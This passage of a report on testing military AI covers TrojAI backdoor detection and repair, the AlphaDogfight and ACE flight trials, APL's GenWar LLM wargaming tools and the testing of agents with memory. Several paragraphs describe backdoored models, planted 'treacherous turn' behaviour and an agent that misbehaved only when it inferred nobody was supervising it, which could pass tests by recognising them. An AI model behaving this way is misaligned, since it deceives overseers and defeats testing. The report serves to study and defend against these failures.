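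Text needs a different approach because a program cannot change one word gradually into another. Purdue's PICCOLO replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those instead. For large language models, the same group's BAIT searches for the attacker's hidden reply rather than the trigger. It tries each word or word fragment as the start of a reply and checks whether, across many ordinary prompts, the model assigns suspiciously high probabilities to the words that follow.

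### How well the detectors did

The table gives results that Reese and colleagues report for four rounds. The model counts are for the withheld test sets.

| Round | Test models | Detector | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | SRI | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| | | Purdue | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 238 | SRI | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | SRI | 1.00 | 0.28 |
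| | | Purdue | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Language models, October 2024 | 136 | All submitted | below 0.6 | above 1.0 |

In the reinforcement learning round, small agents had to cross a grid to reach a goal while avoiding lava. When the trigger appeared, a backdoored agent walked into the lava. SRI's detector measured how small changes to an agent's input would alter its choices, and found that backdoored agents lacked the normal aversion to lava. The detector does not reconstruct a trigger, although the final report groups it with trigger inversion. Without retuning, it reached an AUC of 0.98 on a harder version with randomly placed lava.

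The trigger in that harder version was a cross of lava squares, a pattern that could occur naturally. This is more realistic than a trigger that requires an attacker to alter a sensor's signal. The evaluators also tried to make agents develop a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only while someone can stop it. No agent learned this from rewards that favoured it, but the evaluators could plant similar behaviour.

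The perfect scores in April 2024 are limited evidence of the detectors' accuracy, because the test used only twelve models and the backdoors were easy to find. If six of the models were clean and a detector raised no false alarms, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 40%, at the 95% confidence level. Each backdoored model had learned a fixed trigger and a fixed reply so thoroughly that it would often complete the phrase after seeing its first word.

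For the October round, the evaluators made the triggered behaviour more varied. One model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a fictional product, often one it had made up to suit the question. No detector did much better than chance. Methods like BAIT depend on a fixed reply, which probably explains part of the drop in performance.

### What a flagged model would mean

About half the models in a typical test set had backdoors, but the share among models that people download or buy is probably far smaller. Reese and colleagues report that scans of public model repositories have found no coordinated attack on widely used systems.

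Suppose, using invented figures, that a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, and that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 100,000 models, the detector would flag 90 of the 100 backdoored models and 9,990 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 10,080 flagged models, or 0.9%, would have a backdoor. If half the models in a test set had backdoors, 90% of the models the same detector flagged would have one.

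Such a detector could still help in deciding which models to examine more closely, because a flag raises the probability of a backdoor about ninefold. But the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for even half of the flagged models to have backdoors. The TrojAI test sets were too small to demonstrate a rate that low. The February 2021 set had roughly 144 clean models, so flagging none of them would have shown only that a detector's false-alarm rate was below about 2%.

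### Overfitting and weak transfer

The evaluators tested detectors from three image rounds on models from the other rounds to see whether they had learned general signs of a backdoor. One team's detectors did well in the December 2020 round they were built for, but poorly on the rounds before and after it. The best team's detectors transferred better with each round. Moving from images to language was harder still and required substantial new work from every team.

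In the February 2021 round, detectors often did better on the published models than on the withheld ones, a sign of overfitting. But their test scores were not much better than their holdout scores, so the teams do not seem to have fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

NIST's researchers also studied which settings made detectors fail. For the February 2021 round, the settings they considered allowed about 900 million models, of which they could analyse around 300. In that sample, the model's architecture had little effect on detection, while the length of training and the number of possible answers mattered more. With so few models analysed, these findings are better treated as ideas for further testing than as proof of the conditions under which a detector works.

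### Weaknesses that nobody planted

A model can acquire something like a backdoor by accident. If most of its training photographs of cows show grass, it may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural" trojans. In their military example, a model that learned to associate playing fields with schools might mistake a base for a school if the enemy built a football pitch on it.

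This complicates the scoring, because a detector that finds such a weakness in a clean model is marked as raising a false alarm, even though an attacker could exploit the weakness. The evaluators therefore tried to create trigger-like patches for both the clean and the backdoored traffic sign models from September 2022. They varied the size and position of the patches and made five attempts per model for each type of patch.

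Patches covering 5–15% of the sign were the closest match to the planted polygons, and some of them reproduced a planted trigger. Once the evaluators excluded these, clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable. No small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers worked almost every time. The evaluators concluded that natural weaknesses had not distorted the scores.

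That seems reasonable for small patches on traffic signs, but the experiment doesn't show whether it holds for other kinds of model. An accidental weakness that works 60% of the time may also be serious for users.

### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away every suspect model would be expensive, so the second phase also tested repairs. Its main metric was *fidelity*:

fidelity = (*A*₀ − *A*₁)/*A*₀ × *C*₁/*C*₀.

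*A* is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's result, and *C* is accuracy on normal inputs. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark values before and after the repair. If a repair cuts attack success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For language models, the evaluators replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

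Repairs worked fairly well on images. SRI's best method compared a model's internal activity on a new image with its activity on 300 reference images and corrected the difference. After this correction, attacks on the backdoored models succeeded 7% of the time, and the models were 96% accurate. The final report gives the method's fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another.

The best fidelity shown for language models in the October 2024 round was 0.52, and attacks still succeeded 66% of the time after the repair. The 0.52 overstates the improvement because the formula counts a clean model as fully repaired before any repair. The published averages imply that about 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so a program that did nothing would have scored about 0.43. Reese and colleagues call complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem and warn that a defender cannot be certain a repaired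 model is clean.

### The verdict on large language models

The final report describes large language models as a "security crisis" and says they make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The October 2024 results support the alarm, but "obsolete" is too strong for backdoors that trigger a fixed reply. In Purdue's own tests on 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the older methods tested.

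Backdoors that produce a fixed reply are probably easier to detect than others. Reese and colleagues describe research in which the trigger was a whole topic, such as computer science, rather than particular words. In other research, backdoors survived safety training. The largest models in TrojAI had 9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than today's leading systems have.

AI agents, which use tools and act on a user's behalf, make backdoors even harder to find. In one demonstration, a backdoored agent misbehaved only when it inferred that nobody was supervising it. That backdoor has no suspicious patch or phrase for a detector to reconstruct, and an agent that recognises a test could behave normally during it. The final report recommends combining checks on where models and data came from with input filtering and monitoring of a model's behaviour once it is in use.

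## People working with AI: the AlphaDogfight trials and GenWar

People often monitor an AI in use, as when a pilot watches it fly or an officer reads its advice. *Human-machine teaming* means dividing a task between people and automated systems so that people rely on the machine as much as its performance warrants. People who rely on it too much miss mistakes they could have caught, while those who rely on it too little lose the benefit when it is right, as when a pilot ignores a correct TCAS instruction.

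People are more likely to over-rely on a machine that is reliable. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that more automation improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but also leaves people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails. Testers who study only the machine will miss this part of the risk.

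### The AlphaDogfight trials

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019. It aimed to develop an AI that pilots would trust to fly a dogfight, or close-range air battle, while they managed the wider fight. The AlphaDogfight trials of 2019–2020 first tested whether an AI could learn to dogfight at all.

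*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes APL's part in the contest. APL helped DARPA write the call for proposals and advised the officials who judged the submissions. DARPA chose eight teams, including Lockheed Martin, a university research institute and several small companies. APL, which did not compete, then built the simulator, supplied practice opponents and evaluated the teams' agents.

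The simulator used an open-source flight model to calculate how two F-16s would move. It ran faster than real time, so an agent could practise a huge number of fights. To score, an agent had to keep its opponent inside a cone 3,000 ft long and one degree wide that projected from the nose of the agent's own aircraft. Damage built up for as long as the opponent stayed inside the cone. If one degree is the full angle, the cone is about 52 ft across at its far end, roughly the length of an F-16.

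APL wrote opponents at four levels of skill. "Zombie" flew straight and level at a fixed speed, and "Rosie" made small timed changes in altitude and speed. "BUD FSM" recognised the state of the fight and chose a scripted response, which might be to slow down sharply so that a pursuer overshot. The strongest opponent, "AlphaMav0", learned by fighting earlier versions of itself.

In this self-play, the newest version fought saved versions, facing the stronger ones more often. When it had won a set share of its fights, APL's software added a copy to the saved versions and made the task one step more like a full dogfight. The software ranked the versions by Elo rating, as in chess. APL's developers could also have rewarded particular manoeuvres, but DeMay and colleagues warn that such rewards often encourage unintended behaviour.

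The teams fought APL's agents in November 2019 and January 2020, and one another in May 2020. In the final, which APL broadcast on August 18–20, 2020, a small company called Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Heron's agent, Falco, then won all five fights against an F-16 instructor pilot with the call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft.

### What the 5–0 result leaves out

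Falco had some large advantages. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* reports that Falco always had exact data on the position and motion of both aircraft. A real fighter has to estimate its opponent's position and motion from sensors that can be late, wrong or jammed. Because of the cone, Falco also did not have to learn when to fire. Banger sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset, so neither side had to cope with the physical strain of hard turns.

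The simulation also left out the safety rules of training flights, which keep pilots at least 500 ft apart and forbid nearly head-on gun attacks. Both aircraft broke these rules routinely. The rules would not apply in a real battle, but Banger said that years of following them had made him reluctant to fly like Falco, which won largely through aggressive head-on passes and very accurate aiming. Banger did have one advantage, because he could change tactics between fights and Falco could not learn during the event.

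If the five fights were independent trials, winning all five would support a true win rate above about 55%, at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to one pilot in one simulator. DeMay and colleagues conclude that the best agents could beat expert pilots, but concede that perfect information was unrealistic.

Even a much longer winning streak would be weak evidence that an agent is trustworthy. Before handing over the controls, a pilot needs to know whether the agent will keep a safe distance, break off when told to, and behave sensibly if a sensor fails, and the kill count measured none of these. An agent can shoot well and still fly dangerously low. In earlier trials, Heron's agents dropped below the minimum permitted altitude in almost half of their defensive fights, though Heron trained this out of Falco before the final.

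DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, said he would count the trials a success if they convinced even a couple of pilots that Falco was making smart decisions. Raising pilots' trust is an improvement only if the agent's decisions justify it.

### How ACE measured trust

In ACE, APL became the "experiment integration team", coordinating nine research groups for DARPA. By early 2021, according to APL, it had extended the simulator to two-against-one fights and added missiles. It was also moving algorithms from the simulator onto small uncrewed aircraft to find problems before anyone tried the algorithms on a full-size jet.

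The programme had planned a phase of dogfights between small aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the programme skipped this phase and went straight to a full-size F-16, which saved a year or more. Johns Hopkins APL's *AI-Piloted Aviation* lists live small aircraft among the laboratory's contributions but gives no results from them.

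APL advised researchers on how to measure pilots' trust in AI during flight. A test pilot sat in the back of an L-29 jet fitted with sensors that recorded the pilot's physical responses. Another pilot flew the combat manoeuvres in place of the AI, so the research could start before an AI was ready to fly the jet. SoarTech, one of the AlphaDogfight teams, combined the sensor data with pilots' use of the controls and displays to model their trust, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust*.

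In another live-flight experiment, funded by the Air Force Test Pilot School, nine pilots did a battle-management task while monitoring an autonomous agent in a dogfight. The researchers tracked how often the pilots disengaged the agent, how often they looked across to check on it, and how hard they were working. These measures matched the pilots' own reports well enough to serve as possible real-time signs of trust, but the researchers had not yet determined whether any given level of trust was too high, too low or about right.

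That last step is the hard one because a pilot who checks the agent every ten seconds may be neglecting a dangerous agent or wasting attention on a good one. To tell which, researchers also need to know how often the agent makes serious errors in that situation and how quickly the pilot must react to them.

Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention between the agent and their other tasks. Pilots using it performed better, reported more trust and had a lower mental workload. The agents in these flights only appeared to be in control. The performance gain is encouraging, but the trust gain is harder to interpret because more trust is not always better.

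### AI in a real fighter

The full-size aircraft was the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022, AI agents from three companies and APL flew it against simulated opponents at Edwards Air Force Base. DARPA reported no major problems but noted "some differences" from the simulator's results, without saying what they were.

APL also wrote the software that connected every team's agent to the aircraft. APL says its staff built the simulated weapons, put the training rules and safety protocols into the software, and checked them before flights. Because APL also supplied one of the agents under test, this raises the independence problem again. The Test Pilot School took part in the testing, which helps because it had built none of the agents.

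In September 2023 the X-62A fought a human-piloted F-16 in the first real-world dogfight between an AI and a person. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that safety pilots on board could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights. Kohler does not say who won.

The safety pilots, like the fallback controllers in runtime assurance, were there to take over before a mistake caused an accident. They had little time, because the aircraft came within 2,000 ft of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in 1.1 seconds.

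The clean record is also short. Kohler counts 21 test flights, some of which may not have been dogfights. Even 21 independent dogfights without a disengagement would rule out only a disengagement rate above about 13% per flight. The teams also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way, so the flights did not all test the same system. The flights are good evidence that a careful team can test a learning-based agent in a fighter without an accident, but much weaker evidence of how the agent would do without a safety pilot.

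Later tests have removed some of AlphaDogfight's simplifications. In April 2026 a Lockheed Martin agent on the X-62A used a real infrared sensor to track a T-38 jet, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). The Air Force reported 27 intercepts in eight flights but not the number of attempts. A parallel series tested stricter safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users.

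DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI had flown one of several ordinary F-16s converted for such tests. The pilot can switch between human and AI control. ACE contractors designed the conversion kit, but DARPA does not name them, so it is unclear whether APL was involved. The next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, covers groups of aircraft fighting beyond visual range. At that range, pilots cannot check an agent's choices against what they see outside, and DARPA's outgoing programme manager said that "many hard questions" about trustworthiness remain.

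Pilots are also starting to direct AI aircraft from a distance. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes an F-22 pilot who gave high-level instructions to an uncrewed jet made by Anduril. The jet handles the details itself, and nobody is on board to take over.

### One instruction through GenWar

In a war game, players choose moves in an imagined conflict, and an umpire or a computer decides what happens. APL's GenWar tools use large language models (LLMs) to make these games quicker to set up and play. No alarm goes off when an LLM gives bad advice, so overreliance is harder to notice at a planning table than in a cockpit.

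The tools grew out of an experiment that APL described in March 2025 in *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis*. APL connected an LLM to AFSIM, a government-owned simulation that calculates how weapons, sensors and vehicles would perform. In a test scenario with two friendly players and one enemy, a person or an LLM could take any role. In October 2025 APL announced the GenWar Lab to develop the work.

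*GenWar Sim* is the tool that works with AFSIM. Setting up an AFSIM scenario often takes a team of specialists a month or more, because they have to enter the forces, tactics and terrain in a form the program can use. In GenWar Sim, an LLM does much of this work.

Suppose a player types an instruction to send two patrol aircraft to search the northern strait for submarines. (The instruction is invented, but the steps follow APL's public descriptions.) The LLM converts the sentence into database entries, which would have to specify the aircraft, their task, the area and the time. Code inside the simulation reads the entries and issues commands. AFSIM then calculates where the aircraft fly and what they detect. The result appears in the chat in plain language within about a minute, according to AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*. If the players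 dislike the outcome or think the move was unrealistic, they can go back a turn and try again. A log records what they did.

APL addresses the worry that LLMs make things up by having a simulation, rather than the LLM, decide what happens. Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025) quotes Andrew Mara, APL's head of national security analysis, as saying the simulation "forces the AI to only do things that follow the laws of physics". For example, an order to land aircraft on the moon would fail.

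This protects against impossible orders but not against possible ones that the player did not give. If the LLM sent the aircraft to the southern strait, AFSIM would simulate the search accurately and return a convincing result for the wrong search. TACE's Watchdog has a similar gap, since it cannot detect a wrong target inside the permitted area. In a demonstration that AFCEA describes, players confirm their orders before the simulation runs. That step would catch such errors if the players see the translated order and not just their own words.

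### LLMs as advisers and opponents

*GenWar TTX* is for tabletop exercises, in which leaders talk through a crisis. LLM agents play advisers and enemy leaders, and human players can question them or give them tasks. An earlier APL tool, the Strategic AI Gaming Engine (*SAGE*), entered beta testing in August 2025. It can fill every seat at a simulated National Security Council meeting, and it can also play foreign governments or the umpire who decides the result. APL's October announcement doesn't mention SAGE but describes GenWar TTX in very similar terms, so TTX may be SAGE under a new name, though APL has not said so.

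With LLMs in every role, the software can run hundreds of games in a few days, and analysts can look for patterns in them. James Miller, the APL assistant director responsible for this work, admitted that the all-AI mode "loves to go off the rails". He argued that even strange outcomes can give people something to think about.

The main doubt is whether LLM players behave like real commanders. Benjamin Jensen, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, supports using AI in war games, but he told Defense News that developers had not tested the common models enough on strategy and statecraft (*New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming*, Army Times, 2025, reprinted from Defense News). Playing more games does not solve this, because a model that makes an enemy leader back down too quickly may do so in most of 300 games, and analysts could mistake that bias for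 a finding about the enemy.

Kevin Mather, who leads the GenWar Lab, told AFCEA in January 2026 that the "much harder question" is how well an LLM can replicate an adversary. An easier test, he said, is whether it plays the enemy as well as the human experts who usually take that role. Even if it matched them perfectly, the experts themselves might misunderstand the enemy.

Jensen also worries that strategic analysis could shrink to "Here is what an LLM said". An LLM writes just as fluently when it is wrong, so a player may trust an unfounded answer because it is well written. APL hopes its software will explain why each player, human or AI, made a move, but Richard and colleagues warn that explanations can increase overreliance if they merely make an answer sound more plausible.

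APL replies that it does not present the output as the answer. Mather told Defense News that he would not "remotely claim" the AI players make optimal decisions. He said the tools give "70% to 80% solutions" that help people learn faster, but the tools will not replace full studies. Mara said the aim is to find unusual outcomes and recurring patterns for people to examine.

That is a reasonable defence of GenWar as a brainstorming aid, though the 70–80% seems to be a figure of speech rather than a measured accuracy. It is a weaker defence of some other uses APL has in mind, where people would have good reason to want an answer and little time to question it. Kelly Diaz, the lab's programme manager, suggested to AFCEA that leaders who disagree about a problem could use GenWar Sim to help reach a decision. Miller has described war games as a way to plan the next move during a real crisis.

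APL was delivering tools to users by January 2026. It expected to open a dedicated GenWar facility on its campus that year, but by early December there seemed to be no public report that it had opened. APL does not appear to have published a validation study either. Such a study could compare the LLM's translated orders with those of AFSIM specialists, or have experts and LLMs play the same roles and measure how far their choices differ. The government users may have seen unpublished results.

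### Agents that change after the test

LLM agents become harder to test when they keep memories and choose their own tools. This matters beyond war games because in June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a system of AI agents that will search intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options.

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO. They found eight assumptions behind these practices, and argue that AI agents weaken all of them. Testers may still collect good evidence for a sensible claim, but the argument linking them in the assurance case fails because the agent in service may no longer behave like the one they tested.

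Memory is the clearest example. Suppose an AI adviser passes tests on 100 crises, starting each with an empty memory. Over three weeks of use, it stores a conclusion that the enemy always retreats when threatened, and bases later advice on it. The usual rules do not require a new test because the software version has not changed. An officer taking over a shift may also be unable to tell the adviser's observations from its earlier guesses. Clearing the memory would restore the tested state but remove the continuity that made the adviser useful.

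Tool choice causes a different problem. Testers ordinarily decide what information a system receives, but an agent chooses which databases to search and may choose differently when the scenario changes. If its advice gets worse in a test with a jammed radar, the cause could be the missing radar data or the other sources it consulted instead. An agent may also gain access to a new tool after the test, allowing it to take actions that nobody tested.

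Small variations add up over a long task. If each of 50 steps had an independent 1% chance of error, only about 61% of runs would be free of errors. In practice, each step uses the results of the last, so the errors are not independent and this estimate could be well off. An agent can also reach a good plan after taking a step it had no authority to take. Richard and colleagues therefore want testers to examine the whole sequence of actions as well as the final answer.

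They recommend narrower claims, such as that an agent is fit for one advisory role under stated conditions. Software should check high-consequence actions against explicit rules before the agent carries them out. Test evidence should have an expiry date, and someone should monitor the agent in service. They also suggest recording how often people reject an agent's recommendations and why, since near-universal approval may mean either that the agent is excellent or that nobody is checking its recommendations.

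The review's argument is based on public documents and about a dozen interviews, not experiments. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. The review does not assess GenWar, and APL's public descriptions do not specify whether GenWar's agents keep memories between games or choose their own tools. If they do, a validation study of today's version would need to be repeated as the agents gain experience, even if APL never changed the software.
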